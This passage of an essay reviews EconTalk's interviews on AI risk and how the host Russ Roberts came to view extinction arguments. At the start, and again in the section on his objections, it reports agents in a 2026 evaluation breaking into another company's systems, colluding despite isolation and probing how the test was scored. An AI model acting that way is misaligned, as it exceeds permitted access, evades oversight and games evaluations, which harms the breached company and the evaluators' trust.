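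The most serious test of the "no goals" argument so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which independently assesses AI systems, investigated in August. It found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating and had worked together on the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

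Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they did it without being alive or having evolved. That is strong evidence against Andreessen's 2023 argument that AI, because of what it is made of, would not pursue ends its owners had not chosen. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the agents' aim was closely tied to the test they had been given and people were able to investigate afterwards. METR also did not find a wish to survive or to harm humanity. Mowshowitz discussed OpenAI's failures in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* and argued that modest prudence may not be enough to make highly capable AI safe.

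### The charge that the worriers are a cult

Andreessen also had an explanation for why so many intelligent people disagreed with him. *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, a listener's post, reports him as arguing that the worriers meet all the criteria for an apocalyptic cult, including support for physical violence to prevent the predicted doom. In the essay he added a distinction from the economics of regulation, between "Baptists" and "bootleggers". During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen thought the people calling for AI regulation likewise included both sincere believers and company bosses who wanted to keep out competitors.

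The second part deserves serious consideration. Large companies can afford lawyers and licences that a start-up cannot, so a rule meant to make AI safer may also protect the firms that are already ahead. But Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the opposite result, and discounting arguments because of the speaker's interests would mean discounting his too.

The comparison to a cult is a weaker argument. Prophets of doom have often been wrong, so it is reasonable to be more sceptical of the next one. But the signatories of the statement on extinction included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The violence in question was Yudkowsky's proposal that governments enforce a treaty by airstrike if necessary. That might start a war, which is a strong objection to it, but states already threaten force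 over nuclear weapons without being called cults.

### The dial of progress

In a June 2023 essay, Mowshowitz suggested that Cowen, Andreessen and others like them argued as they did because they believed public debate could not handle nuance. In their view, he wrote, society has in effect a single dial that controls how freely people can build houses, power stations and software without asking permission. Any warning about AI, however specific, turns the dial down for all of these, so on this view it makes sense to cheer for progress whether or not each argument for it is sound.

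He traced the idea to an exchange in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Robin Hanson had proposed deliberately infecting small groups of volunteers in isolation to control the pace of infection. Cowen linked the proposal to the Netherlands, which had a weak lockdown. Hanson protested that he wanted controlled infection with isolation and had never argued for letting the virus spread unchecked. Cowen answered that the result would be much the same in practice, because politics would filter the proposal and "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

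If Cowen was right about the pandemic, the same reasoning could apply to AI. The public would hear "be careful with the few most powerful models" as "be afraid of AI", and legislatures would turn it into rules that protected established companies and did nothing about extinction. This reasoning appeals most to someone who thinks rich countries have made it far too hard to build things. Andreessen had argued along those lines in "It's Time to Build", one of the three essays that Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* calls seminal. Housing, energy and transport all require permits, while software mostly does not. To a person with that view, AI can look like the last area where people are still free to build, and those who worry about it can look like they want to restrict that too.

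Mowshowitz thought the dial partly existed and said that, if there were only one, he would turn it all the way up despite the danger from AI. He hoped that a prosperous and confident society would also make better decisions about AI. But he wanted two dials, one for AI's most dangerous capabilities and one for everything else. He offered the optimists a trade in which the worriers would campaign harder for housing, energy and science, and the optimists would stop using bad arguments against efforts to prevent extinction.

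Hanson, by contrast, openly endorsed the highest setting. He expected very different, machine-based descendants to replace biological humans, which Mowshowitz regarded as extinction. In a reply to the essay, Hanson objected to the word and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we now differ from them. Mowshowitz changed his wording to make clear that "extinction" was his own description.

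Cowen denied that the dial was why he argued as he did. One reader of the newsletter thought instead that he and Andreessen were reasoning towards conclusions they had already reached, as people commonly do. Another guessed that Cowen wanted to push the worriers into making a better case.

The pandemic is also mixed evidence for the theory. Mowshowitz himself noted that advice on masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors became more sensible over time, because some people kept insisting on the details. One reader pointed out that most people are happy to regulate superweapons and don't see this as opposing progress. If voters already make that distinction for bombs, they might learn to make it for a few very large AI models.

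Roberts objected on the show that the theory explains why people might make certain arguments but does not answer them. Cowen's doubts about the missing model would be just as good or bad if his motive were as Mowshowitz described. The cult charge has the same fault. Mowshowitz could reasonably say that he had answered the arguments separately and was now trying to understand why his answers made no difference.

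Roberts also wondered whether the dial measured control rather than progress. Freedom and progress often go together, since people who don't need permission tend to try more things. But a government can speed up a technology, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and a free people can decide not to develop one. Someone who minds control more than slow progress would oppose AI regulation even without expecting great things from AI. This reading of the dial fits Cowen's complaint about the state better than Mowshowitz's does.

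### The two optimists in 2026

Cowen is still unconvinced that AI will destroy the world, and nothing he has said suggests that the worriers have given him the model he asked for. He told EconTalk in February 2026 that he was not worried about AI's effect on the workplace. That year he also signed a statement with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures, including Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, which the Cato Institute discussed on its podcast. According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring enormous wealth and large-scale job losses, so economists and policymakers should act now. Cowen has therefore accepted a case for preparing early for mundane risks, though the evidence for those is also uncertain, but he has not extended it to extinction.

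Andreessen has changed his account of AI less. On The Jordan Harbinger Show he argued that AI will not become autonomous, and in Hermitix's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025) he still held that it is best understood as code. By April 2026 he was arguing that utopians and doomers both overestimate how fast change will come, because a world of 8 billion people is too messy to transform quickly. This is close to Cowen's point about adoption and much more cautious than the title of Andreessen's 2023 essay.

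His position in public life has changed more, and he now sits on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Beyond P(doom)*, a CSIS interview with him, takes its title from the slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It treats AI's transformation of the world as settled and focuses on who will bear the costs, whether institutions can absorb the disruption, and what government and business must each do to make the losses survivable.

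## What Roberts asked and how his view changed

Roberts was more worried about AI in mid-2023 than he had been a year earlier. But he sounded most frightened in March, in the first of the five interviews, and calmer by the end of June.

### From March to June 2023

Roberts began the EconTalk interview with Hoel by congratulating him on being the first person to alarm him about AI. Bostrom had not alarmed him in 2014, when Roberts still thought one could just unplug a troublesome machine. Hoel's image of other human species inviting *Homo sapiens* to their campfire affected Roberts more than any argument did. He said it made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and opened him to the possibility that the more analytical arguments carried some weight.

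Roberts then tested that reaction by asking whether Sydney's conversation with the *New York Times* was a hoax. Hoel thought the reporter knew he had a good story and perhaps encouraged the strangeness, but that Sydney had started much of it. He admitted that he had wondered the same about the Reddit screenshots he used for his essay, and that he had no way to verify them. Nobody could repeat the conversations, because Microsoft had changed the chatbot. He was persuaded because so many different users reported similar things. That is decent evidence that Sydney misbehaved, but weak evidence of how often, since people are more likely to post strange replies than dull ones.

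Roberts also distrusted his own response. In his "saner moments", he said, he saw only a primitive autocomplete. It felt creepy because he was giving its words the meaning they would have if a person said them. A robot might comfort him for the same reason when he was sad, even though he knew it did not care. Hoel agreed that people would constantly read human qualities into these systems, but thought this had no bearing on how intelligent the systems were. Roberts eventually suggested that humanity had reached a watershed, though he conceded that this sounded "just a titch dramatic".

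In March, Roberts told Hoel that the Bing essay had scared him. The listener post *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial* dates his interview with Yudkowsky to 16 April. When he spoke to Mowshowitz on 27 June, he said, "I'm more worried than I was a year ago. But I'm not scared." He credited Yudkowsky with raising his fear a little and said he found neither side convincing. His fright seems to have worn off and left him more willing to take the subject seriously.

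### His objections and the guests' answers

Roberts argued that Hayek's knowledge problem would limit even a very clever AI. Mowshowitz answered that many AIs could each act locally, as people do, without a single planner. An AI in every shop could learn about that shop's customers and respond to prices, which is how Hayek thought people coordinate without anyone in charge.

This answer deals with the objection to a world run by AI, but it also concedes something to Roberts, because separate AIs might compete and keep one another in check, as companies do. The knowledge problem was never much protection against destruction anyway, since wrecking an economy takes far less knowledge than running one.

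Roberts made a related point to Cowen on EconTalk in February 2026. He said that governing is about trade-offs, so nobody can "optimize" it, and he doubted that AI would be good at it. Cowen said he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders and that the real problem was whether people would listen. But even excellent advice from an AI doesn't resolve Roberts's objection. An AI can work out how much cleaner air would add to electricity bills, and people will still disagree about whether the air is worth the money.

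Roberts's doubts about extinction itself concerned motive. He argued that anything that wiped out humanity would need a reason as well as the ability, and that people have not wiped out mice despite being far more intelligent. Mowshowitz replied that mice survive only because getting rid of them would cost too much. If so, their safety depends on the limits of human ability, and an AI with fewer limits would be more dangerous to us than we are to mice. Extinction can also happen without a motive, as when sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo without anyone intending it. But humans are harder to eliminate by accident, because there are billions of them all over the world and they would notice.

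Roberts also observed that his vacuum cleaner does not aspire to be a driverless car. Hoel told EconTalk that a chess program or a self-driving car poses no such threat either, because each does only one thing. He worried about general intelligence, the ability to reason about all sorts of things, and thought language models were already more general than most people, though not yet as intelligent. The vacuum cleaner is not much of a guide to agents, because a general system can find its own ways to finish a task without aspiring to anything, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems in 2026.

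Roberts thought that people misusing AI was a nearer danger than AI acting on its own. He already saw some of this in March 2023. Strangers were emailing him offers to write for a website where he had written every article. On Twitter he had seen a poem about a very controversial topic, supposedly by ChatGPT, but he was sure that a person had written it and did not want to admit it. Hoel told EconTalk that he would not be shocked if language models produced 95% of the writing on the internet within five years, by March 2028, and nearly all of it was junk.

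These nearer harms also make it harder to respond to the more distant one. Roberts thought the political system was bad at responding thoughtfully to existential threats, and he expected it to get worse as people lost the ability to tell humans from machines. Voters who cannot tell who is speaking to them will find it harder to agree on limits for AI.

Roberts thinks intelligence has a mixed record in human affairs. This counts against Andreessen's claim, quoted in the same listener's post, that "Intelligence makes everything better." It also raises a difficulty for Hoel, because the cleverest people often do not hold power. Roberts had told a story that illustrates this, though he was not sure of the exact words. In the story, Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, told President Truman that he had blood on his hands. Truman, who held the power,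 was disgusted because he regarded the decision to use the bomb as his own.

Hoel would answer that the gap in intelligence between Oppenheimer and Truman was tiny. He told EconTalk that all human beings, with their common genetics, might sit at nearly the same point on the full scale of intelligence. If machines can go far beyond that point, the way clever and less clever people get along is a poor guide to how people and machines would. Hoel acknowledged that nobody knows how far the scale extends.

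### Avoiding ruin and asking for a convincing story

Roberts had agreed with Hoel that avoiding ruin, here meaning human extinction, matters more than expected value. Yet in June he still wanted a convincing story before he would be scared. These positions seem to conflict, since someone determined to avoid ruin should not need much convincing.

Repeated gambles show why ruin deserves special treatment. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round, with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the average result by 1.8, so after 20 rounds the average is about 127,000 times the original stake. But the chance of having anything left is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The average is so high because the few gamblers who win every round end up with about a million times their stake.

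The rule that a gambler should walk away from a wheel with a ruinous number on it doesn't help him work out which wheels have one. People can describe many ways a new technology might end the world, and a society that gave up every technology somebody feared would have few left. Roberts therefore had good reason to ask how AI would kill everyone. But "convincing" is a high standard when the risk is ruin. Most people who insure their houses are not convinced that there will be a fire. A story that is merely hard to dismiss should justify cheap precautions, and perhaps some expensive ones.

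Roberts came close to reasoning this way in March. He said he found the thought of limiting the size of companies repugnant, but might consider it if he believed the human race was at stake. He also mentioned ordinary safety regulation, with fines for releasing something toxic. He most liked the idea that researchers who thought their work might destroy humanity would choose to do something else. He did not expect this to happen, because people have always wanted to find out everything, including how to make poisons.

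Roberts doubted that any of this would stop AI. He imagined luring the world's top thousand AI researchers to a conference and sending them into space. Short of that, he thought, people would keep developing AI because they want to make things better, faster and cheaper. Hoel was more hopeful about public pressure. He said companies change their products largely because they do not want people to yell at them, and that the Sydney episode had probably already made them take controlling their systems more seriously. Roberts allowed that countries do not, as far as anyone knows, keep building ever larger nuclear weapons, but he could not say how anyone would enforce a similar limit on AI.

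Roberts's religion affects which outcomes he would consider disastrous. Some people see AI as the next stage of humanity, because it learned from human words, music and art, and they would not mind if it replaced us. Roberts said on EconTalk that he takes the idea of God seriously and believes human beings have a special role in the world, so he does not see being replaced by something supposedly better as a goal. Hoel reached the same conclusion without religion. He compared believing that AI should replace people to worshipping an invented dark lord of the galaxy as a party joke, which is harmless fun until the dark lord's first messengers arrive.

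### Convenience, skill and norms

Much of what troubled Roberts would happen even if AI never harmed anyone deliberately. He expected people to choose convenience over restraint and hand over one task after another. His own preference for driverless cars is an example. In February 2026, shortly after worrying about the millions of people who drive cabs and trucks, he said on EconTalk that he would never choose a human driver over a driverless car. Cowen pointed out that Roberts was not paying the full cost of the ride.

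A second fear, that human skills would decline, was a theme of EconTalk's *Jacob Howland on the Hidden Human Costs of AI* (2023), released the day before Roberts spoke to Mowshowitz. The episode starts with Henry Adams, the American writer who worried in the early 1900s about how quickly railways, telegraphs and aeroplanes were changing society. Howland, a philosopher at the University of Austin in Texas, said that too much leisure is at best a mixed blessing and that technology can lead to intellectual atrophy. He worried most that people who outsource their thinking to machines will surrender their liberty.

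Mowshowitz argues that competition will lead managers to stop checking an AI's decisions. If judgement withers without practice, as Howland fears, then after some years those managers could not check the decisions properly even if they wanted to. A company that planned to take back control in an emergency might find that nobody there still knew how to do the work.

Roberts had also talked with Mike Munger, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, about obedience to the unenforceable. The phrase comes from the English judge Lord Moulton, who used it for the large area of life in which people behave well without being compelled by law. Queuing is a small example, and so is a scientist's decision not to run a dangerous experiment. Roberts feared that such norms may fail with AI. They work best where people know one another and can see who is breaking them, whereas AI companies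 compete for enormous sums and do much of their work in secret. This is awkward for someone with his politics, because norms can restrain people without a powerful state.

### The show as a place for the debate

All the guests had time to explain themselves. Hoel's interview lasted about 85 minutes and Yudkowsky's, by EconTalk's listing, 78, which is close to the length of Andreessen's. Roberts used some of that time to ask questions a newcomer would want answered. He asked Hoel how anyone can train a network to write an essay on the Enlightenment, when an essay has no right answer the way a sum does. Hoel suggested thinking of a Reddit comment cut in half. The network is given the first half and predicts the rest, and its prediction is checked against the real second half.

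Roberts also questioned evidence that supported his guest's argument. Hoel quoted Sam Altman as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. Roberts asked whether Altman had been joking. Hoel said he did not know, but he was sure Altman had been concerned about AI safety.

The weakness of interviewing one guest at a time showed when Andreessen called the worriers a cult. Roberts didn't challenge him, and apologised for that, whereas an opponent in the studio would surely have objected. But two opponents might well have spent the hour on the insult, and Roberts's way of carrying arguments from one guest to another let Mowshowitz answer the knowledge problem at length. Listeners heard each position stated carefully, but they never heard Yudkowsky and Andreessen have to answer each other's best points.

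The surviving reactions are too few to show what listeners in general thought. One reader who shared EconTalk's Yudkowsky interview on LessWrong, a forum where his ideas are well known, thought it was one of Yudkowsky's better recent interviews. The same reader described the response of the show's usual audience as "mixed at best" and blamed the gap between what Yudkowsky takes for granted and what most people know, which is hard to bridge in an hour. The reader suggested something like *Wired*'s videos in which an expert explains one idea at five levels of difficulty. But the reader also noticed commenters who did not accept Yudkowsky's specific arguments even though they said they had read the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning.

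Cowen, in his post about his own episode, called Roberts an excellent host as always. The listener who summarised Andreessen's interview with approval also recommended Yudkowsky's for the other side. But *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI*, a Great Antidote interview with the editor of Reason on another Liberty Fund site, recommends the Andreessen and Cowen episodes as further listening and none of the three with worried guests. Someone who followed only those links would hear that the worriers were "wildly over-reacting" but not their reasons for worrying.

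### EconTalk on AI after 2023

After the five interviews, the show's AI episodes covered a wider range of subjects. One in the spring of 2024 considered an AI simulation of a dead loved one, a subject closer to Roberts's interest in what makes a human life good than to extinction. Technology guests continued to discuss AI in 2025. In February 2026 Roberts read out listeners' ten favourite episodes of 2025, and none had AI in its title. A third of survey respondents chose a conversation with Munger about capitalism.

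That list opened an interview with Cowen, recorded on 24 February 2026, about AI in universities and at work. Roberts raised the fear that half the population might lose their jobs and be unable to buy anything, however cheap. Cowen replied with a version of Say's law, the principle that producing goods also generates the income to buy them. More goods would lead to lower prices and new projects, and therefore new jobs. The principle is more about total income than about who receives it. Cowen expected more billionaires, along with free or nearly free services for the very poorest people.

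Roberts mostly accepted this. He did not expect a world in which eleven people made a fortune and everyone else had cheap products and nothing to do. He disagreed with the words "better off", because people also want work that gives their lives meaning and a chance to improve themselves. He recalled John Maynard Keynes's prediction that later generations would be much richer and take far more leisure. He said Keynes was half right, because people did get richer but kept working hard. Roberts was a little worried about what would happen if the prediction about leisure also came true, and Howland shared that concern.

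They disagreed more sharply about teaching. Roberts described students at Shalem College who had come back from war and were reading the *Iliad*, a poem about wrath and bloodshed, alongside others who had been through the same thing. He said fifteen weeks of conversation with a machine would not be the same. Cowen proposed a trial in which each student could take a single course with AI, in a group if the subject needed one, and the college would see whether students wanted more. Roberts found the idea very appealing but kept asking what the group and its human coach would do together. Cowen's trial would measure what students like, which may differ from what changes them, and Roberts says his college's purpose is to change them.

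The two were closer than one might expect on the risk of intellectual atrophy. Cowen wanted students to spend a third of course time learning to use AI, but also to write without it, because writing is how many people learn to think. To discourage cheating, he would have them produce 2% or 3% of their work in a locked room and call them in for a chat if that work was much worse than the rest.

Neither man mentioned extinction, even when Roberts asked Cowen whether bad governance was his biggest worry in economics or his biggest worry overall. Cowen answered that it was his biggest worry with or without AI. He imagined consultants who earn $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston for $300,000 jobs at an energy company, and wondered how they would vote. He also said that economists have good models of markets but that nobody has very good models of politics. His main worry is therefore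 open to the same objection he made in 2023, when he faulted people worried about AI for having no model.

The interview was about education and jobs, so the lack of any mention of extinction does not prove that Roberts had stopped worrying about it. But he now also had a reason to want AI to advance. He remembered Cowen telling him, probably in their first conversation about AI, that Israel should have its own AI initiative. In 2026 Cowen told him on EconTalk that without AI Israel would be "toast", and Roberts, who lives in Jerusalem, said he was fairly confident that the country was at or near the cutting edge. Falling behind can also look like ruin to a small country with enemies, and the rule Roberts had given Hoel does not cover a technology that might protect such a country but might also endanger humanity.

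Near the end, Roberts asked whether Cowen was confident that people would be happy in the world they were entering. Cowen said that people generally do not love change, and that many disliked the Industrial Revolution while it was happening, although he considers it the best thing that ever happened to humanity. He thought AI would mostly be too difficult or too costly to stop. Roberts agreed. He had said the same to Hoel three years earlier, when he was frightened.
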